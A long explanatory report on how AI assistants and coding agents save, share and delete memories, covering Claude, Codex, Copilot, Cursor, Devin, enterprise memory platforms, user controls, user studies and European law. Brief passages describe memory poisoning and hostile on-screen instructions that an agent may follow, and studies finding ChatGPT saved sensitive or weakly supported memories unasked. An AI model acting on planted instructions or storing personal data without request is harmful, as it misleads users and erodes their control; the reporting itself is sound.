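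An experimental option in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, moves repository memories out of GitHub's cloud and into a file in the repository. An agent can then save its notes and its code in the same set of changes, called a commit. Colleagues could review the notes like any other change, but an organisation's rules for Copilot's cloud memory don't apply to the file.

### Codex waits until the work is over

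OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) introduced memory for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex uses background synthesis. Once a session has been idle for a while, Codex extracts useful material and then combines it with notes from other sessions. OpenAI's *Memories* describes separate settings for the model used in each step. Codex skips very short sessions and removes passwords and other secrets from what it writes. It can also postpone the process when the user is close to a usage limit.

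Codex waits before summarising a session, which keeps it from summarising half-finished work but also means that a correction may not reach the next session. The default wait is 12 hours, according to *Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide to Codex. On that setting, a developer who corrects Codex at ten in the morning and opens a new session at two that afternoon would have to repeat the correction. Vaughan also lists a default that removes material after 60 days without use.

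Like Claude Code, Codex stores its memories as files on the user's machine. Codex's files also include supporting evidence from earlier sessions, so users can compare the summaries with it. But OpenAI advises users to treat the files as generated output and not to rely on editing them by hand. Rules that must always apply belong in AGENTS.md, an instruction file that people write and that several companies' agents can read.

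As of May 2026, Codex's memories were off by default. At launch they weren't available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, but OpenAI later extended them to those regions, where they are also off by default. Developers can stop Codex from creating memories from any session that used web search or other outside tools.

Chronicle, an optional add-on, builds memories from captures of the user's screen, so Codex can remember material that nobody typed into a session. OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that this increases the risk of Codex following hostile instructions shown on the screen.

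### Cursor and Windsurf step back

In 2025, Cursor could save memories automatically. According to its documentation from that August, a second model monitored the conversation and extracted things worth keeping, and the main agent could also save memories. They applied only within one project. In November, users noticed that the feature had disappeared. A reply in the forum thread *Are my memories gone?* (2025) confirmed that Cursor had intentionally removed it from version 2.1. The reply told users to export their memories into rules but gave no reason for the removal.

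Some users had trouble with the change. In *Memories not showing*, one user couldn't find the export option. In *Can't clear memories*, another reported in December that the agent still listed 32 memories, though the controls for deleting them were gone. The agent's list is weak evidence of what it could actually read, but the user had no obvious way to check.

As of August 2026, Cursor's *Rules* describes only instructions that people manage for a project, user or team, along with AGENTS.md, though people can ask the agent to write a rule. Cursor also warns companies not to rely on these instructions as their only security control, for much the same reason that Anthropic separates context from enforcement.

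Cursor still uses memory for some agents. In March 2026, it introduced Automations, agents that run on a schedule or in response to events such as a Slack message. According to Cursor's *Automations*, these agents have a memory tool for learning from earlier runs. A developer working in the editor can repeat a correction, but there may be nobody present to do so when an agent starts automatically.

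Windsurf, another code editor, has moved in a similar direction. Its owner, Cognition, renamed it Devin Desktop in June 2026 and replaced its agent, Cascade, with Devin Local. Cascade automatically saved memories on the user's machine, separately for each workspace, and retrieved them when they seemed relevant. Even then, Cognition's *Memories & Rules* recommended written rules for anything important, because a team can share them, track changes to them and control when they apply.

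As of October 2026, Devin Local keeps no automatic memories between sessions. In *Controls*, Cognition tells users to move important memories into skills, which are folders of instructions and supporting files. The agent receives a short description of each skill and opens the rest when a task needs it. Memories may return, since Cognition lists them among the features Devin Local doesn't have yet.

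Cognition's cloud agent, Devin, suggested items for a shared collection called Knowledge, and users could edit, save or dismiss each suggestion. As of November 2026, Cognition is moving that collection into skills too.

| Agent and date | Notes the model writes without a request | Default | Sessions that can use them | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Claude saves files during a session | On in local sessions | One repository on one machine | None |
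| GitHub Copilot, November 2026 | Agents save facts and preferences during a session | On for individual plans; organisations must enable it | Facts: anyone with memory in the repository. Preferences: one user | 28 days without use |
| OpenAI Codex, May 2026 | A background process summarises idle sessions | Off | The user's later sessions on that machine | 60 days without use, according to Vaughan |
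| Cursor editor, August 2026 | None | Removed in November 2025 | None | Does not apply |
| Devin Local, October 2026 | None | No such feature | None | Does not apply |

Only some coding agents have followed the chatbots towards automatic memory. Anthropic and GitHub turned it on by default, while Cursor and Cognition removed it from their main editors. Cursor's and Cognition's agents can still write lasting instructions, but a person usually has to ask for them or choose to keep them. A team that stores these instructions in its repository can review each change.

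Those instructions can also pass between products. Claude Code versions 2.1.277 and later can read AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md. If a developer asks Cursor's agent to add a rule to that file, a later Claude Code session can start with that rule, even with auto memory off.

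## How do enterprise platforms store memory and share it between agents?

Coding agents can share knowledge through a project's repository. Agents that process invoices or answer customers often have no shared folder like this, so enterprise platforms provide memory stores, which are collections of records or files that developers can connect to one or more agents. A company can use these stores to keep each employee's memories separate, or to let an agent working for one employee learn from a session with another.

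### A store that looks like a folder

In Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's platform for enterprise agents, each session runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files. Each memory store has a folder in the sandbox under `/mnt/memory/`, and the agent reads and edits memories with the same tools it uses for other files. Anthropic says it chose this design because agents use memory best when it builds on tools they already have.

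For each store, the software adds a short note to the system prompt with the store's name, location, access mode and description. The developer can add up to 4,096 characters of instructions, such as "Check before starting any task." The memories stay in their files until the agent opens them, so even a correctly filed lesson has no effect if the agent doesn't open the file.

Developers can attach a store only when they create a session, and they can't remove it while the session runs. Its contents can still change during that time. According to Anthropic, writes "stay in sync across sessions that share it", so information can pass between sessions running at once, as well as from an earlier session to a later one.

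Access is read-write by default. If the developer chooses read-only, the file system rejects any attempt by the agent to write, but the agent still reads whatever other agents or people have put there.

A session can use up to eight stores, each holding up to 10,000 memories, so the agent can access at most 80,000. When a store is full, the agent can edit existing memories but can't create new ones. Anthropic recommends several small stores, such as one for each user, one for shared knowledge and one for each project. If a store grows beyond its original purpose, the developer can attach a new one for writing and keep the old one as read-only.

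Shared stores also need protection against simultaneous edits. Suppose two programs open the same memory about a supplier. One adds the supplier's new address and saves. The other then adds a phone number to its older copy and saves, which would erase the address. To prevent this, a program can send its update with a hash of the text it originally read, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. The platform applies the update only if the stored text still has the same hash. Otherwise, the program has to read the new version and try again.

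This check is optional, and Anthropic's documentation describes it for updates made through the developer interface, not for edits agents make in the folder. The launch post says more broadly that several agents can work in one store without overwriting each other's changes. Neither protection would stop two agents from saving contradictory rules in separate files.

### From one employee's session to another's

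Suppose a company gives its finance agents one memory store that they can all read and write. Maya asks the invoice agent to import a batch of German invoices into the accounting system, and the import fails. After several attempts, the agent finds that the system can't read amounts written with a decimal comma, such as 1250,00. It changes the commas to points, and the import works. It then saves the note "Replace commas with points in amounts before importing." to the shared store, in a file called `imports.md`.

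On Wednesday, Tom asks the travel-expenses agent to import a hotel bill from Munich. This agent has different instructions and has never worked for Maya, but its session starts with the same store attached. It opens `imports.md`, changes 310,50 to 310.50 and succeeds on the first try. In the earlier notation, Tom's result is

y(Tom) = f(x(Tom), g(m, r(Maya)))

where r(Maya) is the transcript of Tuesday's session. Nothing that Tom typed explains why his agent changed the comma.

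On Thursday, Tom has a $1,250 hotel bill from Chicago. Americans use the comma to separate thousands, so an agent that follows the note literally will import the amount as 1.250 and record it as $1.25. The note was right for every invoice in Maya's batch, but it omitted the condition that made it right. A capable model might well notice the problem, but the accounting system would probably accept 1.250 because it is a valid number.

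The same thing can happen with no employee present. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that stay idle until an event triggers them, such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program. In each run, the agent starts a session, does the work and saves information for later runs. If two such agents share a store, one can act on the other's mistaken note before anyone has seen the result.

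Anthropic suggests a read-only shared store, with writable stores for individual users. If the company followed this suggestion, Maya's lesson would stay in her store until a person or a background process copied it to the shared one. That would give the company a chance to catch the missing condition before sharing the lesson, but it would also delay correct lessons. Making the shared store read-only also limits the damage from a planted memory, because an agent that reads hostile text can't save it where every other agent will find it.

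### Dreaming over many sessions

Dreaming, Anthropic's background synthesis for agents, can collect lessons from many sessions. Anthropic launched it on 6 May 2026 at its Code with Claude conference, although the company's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) is now dated 19 May. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reported the launch that day, and Willison (2026) covered it from the conference in *Live blog*. In June, Anthropic asked developers to request access to the research preview, which supported three models. By November, the preview's documentation no longer asked developers to request access and listed ten supported models.

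Dreaming works on a copy of a memory store. The developer chooses which past sessions to review and which model reviews them. A run takes from minutes to a few hours. The developer can guide it with instructions such as "focus on coding-style preferences", but Anthropic warns that instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect. If a run fails or the developer cancels it, a partly finished store remains.

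The developer picks the sessions, so they can come from several agents. Anthropic says dreaming can find patterns that no single agent could see, including recurring mistakes and preferences that a team shares. At the launch, Willison watched a demonstration with agents for landing imaginary drones on the moon. In it, an overnight run produced a file called `descent-playbook.md`. In the finance example, a run that read both Maya's and Tom's sessions might replace the comma rule with separate rules for German and American amounts.

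Anthropic says developers can review the changes first or let dreaming update memory automatically. In the documented version, the new store has no effect until the developer attaches it to a session, so "automatically" presumably means that the developer's program attaches it without anyone reviewing it. Sessions already running keep the old store. Sessions that use only the new store may lack anything agents saved in the old one after the platform copied it.

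Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) tested dreaming on, among other things, the video game *Pokémon Red*. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the research, describes a run in which Claude had to cross a cave from west to east. Claude had wrongly noted that a building by the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the next city. When the researchers then ran dreaming on the same notes, Claude checked them against the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the error. With the corrected note, it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

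This is one error in one game, and the log contained the evidence to fix it. Tuesday's transcript would contain no evidence against the comma rule, because the rule worked for every invoice Maya had.

The researchers also had Claude build a wiki from about 350,000 internal documents from the software company Stainless. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that the score on 25 questions rose from 13% to 48% as Claude built and refined the wiki over 128 sessions. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), adds that ordinary search scored 53% without the wiki and 61% with it. The wiki alone seems to have done slightly worse than search, and the eight-point gain from combining them was measured on only 25 questions.

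The wiki helped more with documents about company mergers. Portfolio reports that Claude correctly answered 87% of questions that required several sources when it used its wiki, against 73% when it searched the documents directly. But the wiki brought no clear benefit on another task, described in the Korean summary, that Claude could mostly solve by finding a single document. Building and maintaining a wiki also takes extra computing, so it makes most sense for a company whose agents often combine information from many places.

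### AWS: from events to reflections

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, separates raw conversations from lasting memories in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory. As of April 2026, according to AWS's *How it works*, short-term memory stores messages and tool calls as timestamped events that can't be edited later. Each event belongs to a session and to an "actor", which can be a person, another agent or a piece of software. If a customer returns a week after a support conversation, the agent can reload that conversation from its events.

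AWS creates long-term memory records only if the developer chooses at least one "strategy", which determines what to extract. A background process then extracts that information from new events and consolidates it with existing records. Agents can find the records by semantic search, which matches by meaning rather than exact words.

AWS publishes its default prompts, which show in unusual detail how the model decides what to write to memory. In the prompt for facts, AWS tells the model to extract information only from the user's messages and to treat the assistant's messages as supporting context. This should make the model's own guesses less likely to be stored as memories, though the prompt also allows logical inferences from the conversation.

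For each extracted fact, a second prompt tells the model to add a record, update an existing one or skip the fact. If the memory already records that someone likes pizza, the model should skip "loves pizza". If a new fact contradicts an old one, the model adds it as a separate record, so in the earlier grant report example, both deadlines would remain. This preserves history but leaves more work to do when memories are retrieved.

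In December 2025, AWS added episodic memory, which records how tasks went. It is better suited to lessons such as the one about decimal commas, which facts about users wouldn't cover. Kamino's *I tried the newly added long-term memory strategy "Episodic memory"* (2025) explains that the software waits until it determines that an episode is complete. It then records the situation, the intention, how well things went, the reasons for that assessment and a reflection. A further step compares episodes to find, for example, failed approaches and what fixed them.

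Kamino tested this by deliberately giving wrong answers to an agent that set mathematics problems. According to the log timestamps, the software began building the episode about 16 minutes after the last message and started the broader reflection seven seconds later. The test confirms that the process runs without a user request, but not that the reflections improve later work.

AWS creates each episode from a single session, but its reflections can draw on many sessions. Developers control whose episodes a reflection covers with namespaces, which are paths that work like folder names. If the path for reflections includes an actor's identifier, they cover only that actor's episodes. Otherwise they cover everyone's, and AWS warns developers to consider the privacy implications. AWS also allows several agents to use one memory. If Maya's and Tom's agents share a memory and the path omits the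 identifier, Maya's episode could contribute to a reflection that Tom's agent retrieves the next day.

### Google and Microsoft: one user at a time

As of June 2026, Google's Memory Bank keeps a separate, isolated collection of memories for each label, called a scope, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*. The scope comes from the user's ID by default, but a developer can supply a different one. Two agents that used the same scope for a finance team could therefore draw on the same memories.

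Memory Bank treats contradictions differently from AWS's default prompt for facts. When new information contradicts a memory, it can update or delete the old entry, according to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*. The new grant deadline could then replace the old one, but if the software extracted a wrong date from the conversation, that date could replace a correct one.

Automatic extraction in Memory Bank does not process the agent's tool calls or their results. In the finance example, it would miss the failed import and could capture it only if Maya or the agent mentioned it in the conversation. Even then, it saves only information that fits its topics, which by default are the user's personal information, the user's preferences, important events or outcomes, and explicit requests to remember or forget. A developer who wants to save technical lessons can define another topic or have the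 agent write memories directly.

Microsoft's version, part of Foundry Agent Service, was in preview as of June 2026. By default, it stores user profiles, procedures and summaries of past chats. A store can have up to 100 scopes, with up to 10,000 memories in each. Microsoft can take the scope from the user's sign-in, and it advises developers to create a separate store for each agent. In an example Microsoft published in August 2026, a user tells an agent his favourite colour. The agent recalls it when he asks in his next conversation, but uses none of his memories when a second user asks the same question.

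A developer who follows this advice keeps Maya's lesson from Tom's agent, because the two sessions involve different users and different agents, and either difference is enough to separate their memories. Microsoft says developers who call the memory interface directly have to specify the scope themselves, so they could presumably choose a scope shared by a team.

The procedures in Microsoft's design are closest to Maya's lesson. Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) describes software that reviews an agent's past runs for successful patterns, inefficient routes and missing steps. The software then writes memories that state when a procedure applies and which actions and checks it requires. Recording when to use a rule is a sensible protection against the Chicago mistake, although the software can record only the conditions it has identified.

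Microsoft reports an improvement of about 5% with procedural memory on two benchmarks, STATE-Bench and Tau-Bench, but doesn't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. On STATE-Bench it also tracks pass^5, which measures whether an agent completes the same task on all five attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing this if the attempts are independent. Small gains in reliability can therefore matter a lot to a company that runs the same task every day.

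| Platform and date | Who shares memory in the usual setup | How Maya's lesson could reach Tom's agent | What happens to a contradicted memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents, November 2026 | Every session with the store attached | The developer attaches one store to both agents' sessions | An agent can edit it; dreaming replaces it with the latest value |
| Amazon AgentCore Memory, April to July 2026 | One actor, for facts | Both agents use one memory, with reflections drawn from all actors | The default prompt for facts adds a second record |
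| Google Memory Bank, June 2026 | One user | The developer gives both agents a common scope | The software updates or deletes it |
| Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 | One signed-in user | The developer gives both agents a common store and scope | A model resolves the conflict |

All four platforms can keep each user's memories separate, as consumer chatbots do. In the consumer apps for ChatGPT and Claude, memory belongs to one account and, apart from imports, comes from that person's own chats, files and connected apps. On an enterprise platform, the developer decides how many people's sessions contribute to a memory and how many can use it. GitHub's repository facts fall in between, because colleagues share them but they apply to only one repository.

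### How much it helps

Anthropic compared agents with and without memory on database questions from CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning over time. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 and 0.644, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. Memory made far more difference than the choice between the two models, though a benchmark of this kind favours agents that can remember.

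Writing more notes doesn't necessarily improve results. In about 10,000 steps of *Pokémon Red*, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files and won one badge, while Claude Fable 5 wrote ten files and won four. Qubit reports that Sonnet 3.7's detailed records quickly went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of its lead came from better notes.

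Anthropic's announcement of memory in Managed Agents cites improvements that customers attribute to the feature. The online retailer Rakuten reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency, and Wisedocs, which checks documents, reports 30% faster verification. The announcement doesn't describe how the customers measured these results. It also doesn't define a first-pass error or give the number of tasks, so readers can't tell whether Rakuten's 97% reduction involved dozens of errors or thousands.

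Anthropic also says that completion rates rose about sixfold when Harvey, a legal AI company, tested dreaming, but again it doesn't describe the method. Because a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have been finishing no more than about 17% of the test tasks before. The agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools, much like the decimal-comma rule. If a few such obstacles were blocking most of the tasks, a few correct notes could explain a very large gain.

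## What can users see, change and delete?

Developers decide what happens to memories on enterprise platforms, while account holders have much of that control in consumer apps. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people view and correct their memories and turn memory off, but similar-looking controls can have different effects. The table is based on OpenAI's help page from October 2026, Anthropic's from November and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), with some details from earlier announcements and press reports.

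| Control | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for personal accounts | On in most countries; off in the EU as of 2025 | On | On in at least some countries; needs consent in the EU and UK |
| Account switch | Turns memory off; past chats remain | Offers a choice between pausing and resetting | Stops new memories; old ones remain |
| Memory off for one ordinary chat | None listed | Yes, before the first message | Personal Intelligence can be off for a single prompt |
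| Temporary chat | Creates no memories; the user chooses whether it uses existing ones | Incognito chat, which creates no memories | Creates no memories; Google keeps it for 72 hours |
| Viewing | A high-level summary or the older list | Every saved topic | A summary, in some countries |
| Editing | Correct the summary or a saved item | Edit a topic or ask in a chat | Rewrite a line or ask in the summary window |
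| Deleting one memory | Leaves the chat it came from | Leaves the chat it came from | Leaves the chat it came from |
| Full reset | "Delete and turn off memory" | "Reset memory", which includes projects | No single command listed |
| Sensitive topics | Can appear if the user shares them | Off by default; some kinds never saved | Gemini may use what the user shared in chats |
| Employer's administrator can switch off | Memory, for the workspace or for some roles | Memory for the whole organisation | Temporary chats and chat deletion |

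### What "off" turns off

A memory switch can stop an assistant from reading old memories, writing new ones, or both. When a ChatGPT user turns memory off, past chats stay in the history, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Someone who switches memory off for a difficult month could therefore find details from that month in the memory summary later. Claude doesn't add chats held during a pause to memory after the pause ends, because it saves topics during a chat and no later process reviews the ones it missed.

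OpenAI says it may still make limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations when ChatGPT's memory is off, including in temporary chats. Turning memory off may therefore not guarantee that every session starts completely fresh.

In Gemini, the Keep Activity setting controls whether chats stay in the user's Google account, and the Memory setting controls whether Gemini builds a profile from them. According to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*, Keep Activity is on by default for adults with personal accounts, and Gemini can't form memories without it. Turning Memory off stops Gemini from adding facts but doesn't delete the ones it already has.

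Users can delete those facts from Gemini's memory summary, but India TV News' *Google Gemini gets new Memory Summary tool* reports that the summary is available only while both switches are on. It's therefore better to delete old facts before turning Memory off. Similarly, Claude users can delete individual memories only while memory is on.

Claude also lets users turn memory off for one chat. In that chat, Claude doesn't use saved topics, add new ones or search past conversations. The chat stays in the history, however, so Claude can find it by searching from a later chat, which it can't do with an incognito chat.

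A temporary chat in ChatGPT adds nothing to memory, and the user can either let it draw on existing memories or choose "Unpersonalized" to prevent that. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and ChatGPT may use it for memory. A locked chat can use existing memories, but messages sent while it is locked don't personalise regular chats. If the user permanently unlocks it, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for memory.

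### Memory on a work account

Employers can override some of these choices. The owner of a Claude workspace can turn memory off for everyone but can't turn it on for an individual member. Turning it off doesn't delete existing memories, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. Members can't view or delete their entries while memory is off, although a retention period set by the organisation may delete old ones.

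Anthropic says an organisation's owners can't open a member's memories in the app. But conversation exports include memory entries, so an owner who exports the organisation's data can presumably read them there. Those exports also include incognito chats, which Anthropic keeps for at least 30 days on work plans.

Google gives employers more control over the chats themselves. According to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*, administrators can stop employees from starting temporary chats or deleting conversations. Employees can do both by default, except in organisations that use Vault, Google's record-keeping service, for Gemini. If such an organisation allows deletion, a deleted chat disappears for the employee, but Google keeps it for as long as the employer's rules require. Gemini shows employees a warning that administrators may still be able to see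 it.

ChatGPT workspace owners can manage memory settings and role permissions. OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to enter protected health information when using the newer form of memory, because its US health privacy agreement with them doesn't cover that feature.

### Removing one fact

An assistant can store a fact in several places and restore it to one from another. An entry deleted from the memory m may return if the transcript r still exists and the write rule g can read it again. Deleting only the transcript may leave the entry in place, because the entry can be a separate copy.

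Suppose a woman told her assistant in March that she was planning to leave her job. She also uploaded her CV, and the assistant read an email from a recruiter through her connected Gmail account. She now wants the assistant to have no access to information about her plans.

In ChatGPT, she might first choose "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, that option reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. To remove the fact itself, she has to do the following:

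1. Find the copies. She can read the memory summary, ask ChatGPT what it remembers, search her chats and check the sources listed below any answer that mentioned her plans.
2. Delete the item from the summary and, if there is a separate saved memory, from that list too.
3. Delete the chat where she first mentioned her plans and any others that contain them, including archived chats.
4. Delete the CV from her ChatGPT file library.
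5. Delete the recruiter's email or disconnect Gmail. Disconnecting it prevents future access but doesn't remove conversations that already used the email, so she has to delete those as well.
6. Edit her custom instructions if she mentioned the plans there.
7. Wait for the changes to take effect. OpenAI doesn't say how long this takes, and it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

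The third step also removes anything useful in the same chats. Deleting only the March chat can leave behind a saved memory made from it, and ChatGPT can still draw on the chat if she deletes only the saved memory.

Claude requires fewer steps, partly because its memory consists of separate topics:

1. Turn memory on if it is paused. In Settings, open "Your Claude" and select "Manage" next to "Your memory".
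2. Read every topic that might mention the plans. One topic might cover her career and another her manager. She can edit out the relevant sentence or delete the whole topic.
3. Check the memory of any project in which she discussed leaving, because chats outside the project can refer to it.
4. Delete the original chats. On a paid plan, she could instead turn off chat search, but the text would remain in her history.

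Deleting the chats in the last step also helps keep the fact from coming back. If Claude found the March conversation while searching in a later session, it might save her plans again.

Both assistants also accept requests to forget something. But a request such as "forget that I'm leaving my job" contains the fact, and the chat where she types it stays in her history, so she would need to delete that chat too.

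Google tells Gemini users to delete a past chat if they don't want it to personalise later answers. Removing a line from the memory summary doesn't delete the original conversation, as TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* points out. Instructions the user has explicitly saved remain until the user deletes them. If information came from a connected app, deleting the email or photo may take days to affect Gemini. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and Google keeps copies of those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes the originals.

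A full memory reset doesn't always remove the material the memories came from. Claude's "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including those in projects, and memory starts from scratch if the user turns it on again. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the summary but leaves the chats. Unless the user deletes those too, ChatGPT may build a similar summary from them when memory is next on.

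### What the memory page leaves out

ChatGPT may still remember a fact that doesn't appear in the summary. OpenAI says the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, or that come from sources it doesn't display individually.

The list of sources under an answer may link to a past chat, a file or an email, but OpenAI says it may not show every factor that shaped the response. A complete list is difficult to produce when ChatGPT combines details from many chats. If it says that a user likes quiet restaurants, it could be drawing on one complaint or on small hints in forty conversations, and in the second case there may be no single source to open. Shared links omit the list, so someone who receives a personalised answer through one can't use the list to check what ChatGPT drew on.

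Claude's topics are easier to inspect. Anthropic says the page lists everything Claude remembers, and users can read each entry in full. The list doesn't include old chats that Claude can find by searching, but when Claude refers to one, it links to the conversation.

The programmer Simon Willison gave an early look at the hidden part of ChatGPT's memory in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). He asked ChatGPT to print the profile it received at the start of his chats. The output covered his work, cooking and fondness for pelicans, along with statistics such as his average message length, the age of his account, and an assessment that 25% of his recent messages were of "good interaction quality" and 7% of bad quality. A model can make mistakes when reciting its context, but details such as his location and subscription were specific enough to check.

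Willison objected mainly that he had lost control over what reached the model. With the earlier list of saved memories, he could read each note and delete the ones he didn't want. When he uploaded a photo of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume, it added a sign for Half Moon Bay, where he lives, because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. Memory also spoiled a test of whether a model could work out where he had taken a photograph. ChatGPT already had the name of his town, so he had to start again. He conceded that the profile was a fairly sensible summary of his old conversations.

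At the time, he found he could limit the feature only by turning it off or archiving chats he didn't want it to use. Archiving no longer looks dependable, because OpenAI now says remembered information can remain in archived chats.

In August 2025, OpenAI added an option to limit memory to a single project, which Willison described as exactly what he had asked for. He could now keep the pelican chats in one project without affecting his other work, and use an unpersonalised temporary chat for a photo test. The summary introduced in June 2026 restored some of his ability to inspect and correct what ChatGPT remembers. It doesn't fully answer his objection, because details outside the summary can still affect an answer. He had also suggested a memory checkbox in each chat, which is close to what Claude now offers.

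### How often users asked ChatGPT to save something

Two studies of real ChatGPT accounts suggest that most users decide what to keep only after ChatGPT has saved it. Both cover the older list of saved memories, because the exported chat data recorded each save.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (February 2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed ChatGPT data from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their legal right to obtain the data and then donated it. The data contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users. The researchers checked the user's message before each memory for words such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory", and found such wording for only 84 memories, or 4%.

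Keyword matching can miss requests. Someone who types "from now on, answer in Spanish" wants a lasting change but uses none of the researchers' keywords. The keywords are all English, and 30 of the 65 people with saved memories wrote mainly in other languages.

A second study used a broader search and got almost the same result. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026), Zaman and Hoque studied donated chat histories from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 7,051 saved memories from 766 users. Using a search that covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings, they classified 95.36% of the memories as automatic and 4.64% as requested.

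The agreement makes it unlikely that English keywords alone explain the first result. Both methods would still miss requests with unexpected wording, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

OpenAI later said its original memory relied on strong cues, which seems hard to reconcile with these results. One explanation is that ChatGPT saved little, but usually without being asked. The memories in the second study came from no more than about 4% of the conversations. Some of them may also have followed a cue other than a direct request, such as a user stating a firm preference.

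OpenAI's published policy allowed automatic saving. Around February 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers", but also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Users could review and delete those details later. Both studies show that users' control came mostly after ChatGPT had saved something, though neither shows that OpenAI broke its rule on useful context.

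OpenAI also said it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. But when Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the memories, it labeled 7% as containing what European law calls special-category data, such as information about health, religion or ethnicity. ChatGPT's memories of more than a third of participants included health information.

Seven per cent is about 144 memories, but the researchers detected only 84 requests to save anything. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive information, about 60 sensitive memories would have had no detected request. But when two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 memories by hand, they agreed with the model's labels only 74% of the time on average. The policy probably failed in some cases, but these data give only a rough idea of how often.

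The model also labelled 52% of the memories as psychological, most often because they recorded a desire or goal. Such a memory can be personal without falling into a protected category, such as one user's fear of failure when making career decisions.

Most memories had some basis in what users had typed. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing earlier material, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. In one weakly supported case, someone asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some apparently unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

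The study's more prominent figure, 84%, is weaker evidence of accuracy. It is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared memories only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the figure was 63%.

Zaman and Hoque's health results need careful reading. They labelled 41.11% of the memories as health-related, but most of those contained an age, gender or occupation that gave context to a health question. They also gave 81.69% of all memories the lowest risk score, which they defined as containing no personal health data or only general questions. By that measure, about 18% contained personal health information. At least 1,608 memories had both a health label and a score of "no risk".

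They also argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk medical information. Their totals don't support this, since they rated nearly equal shares of conversations (3.62%) and memories (3.63%) as high or extreme risk. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memories.

Their individual examples also show that ChatGPT could save a temporary complaint, such as a persistent dry cough, as if it were a lasting fact. This could lead to mistakes in a later session, even if such cases were uncommon. Users might not notice the save, since the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear in Zaman and Hoque's own tests.

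### Access and erasure under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights that don't depend on an app's settings. Article 15 lets them obtain a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. They can also ask a company to correct inaccurate data. Article 17 lets them have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on and it has no other legal basis for keeping the data. There are exceptions, including for legal claims.

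The legal definition of personal data covers any information about an identifiable person, true or false, so even a wrong guess about an account holder's taste in music would count. Dash and colleagues classified only 28% of the memories they studied as personal data, but nearly every memory about an account holder arguably qualifies under the legal definition.

The law also protects people mentioned in someone else's chats. If a user tells an assistant about a colleague's illness, the colleague has no settings page that shows the memory. The colleague could in principle make a legal request but may never learn that the memory exists.

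Google says it relies on consent for Gemini's Memory feature under EU and UK law, and users can withdraw that consent at any time. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* said the setting would be on by default in Canada. Google says eligible users can correct details in the memory summary, but Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja zdradza, co o tobie wie. Teraz możesz edytować jej pamięć*, a Polish news report, says the summary was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria as of November 2026. Users in Poland can delete chats or submit a formal request but can't edit the summary directly.

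Getting a copy of ChatGPT's memories may also have become harder. The exports that both research groups used contained individual memory entries, but current exports don't, as far as Zaman and Hoque know. European users can still request the missing information from OpenAI under their right of access. Anthropic says Claude's exports include all memory data.

### When a court stopped deletion

In 2025, a US court temporarily prevented OpenAI from deleting chats that users wanted removed. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the court wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence.

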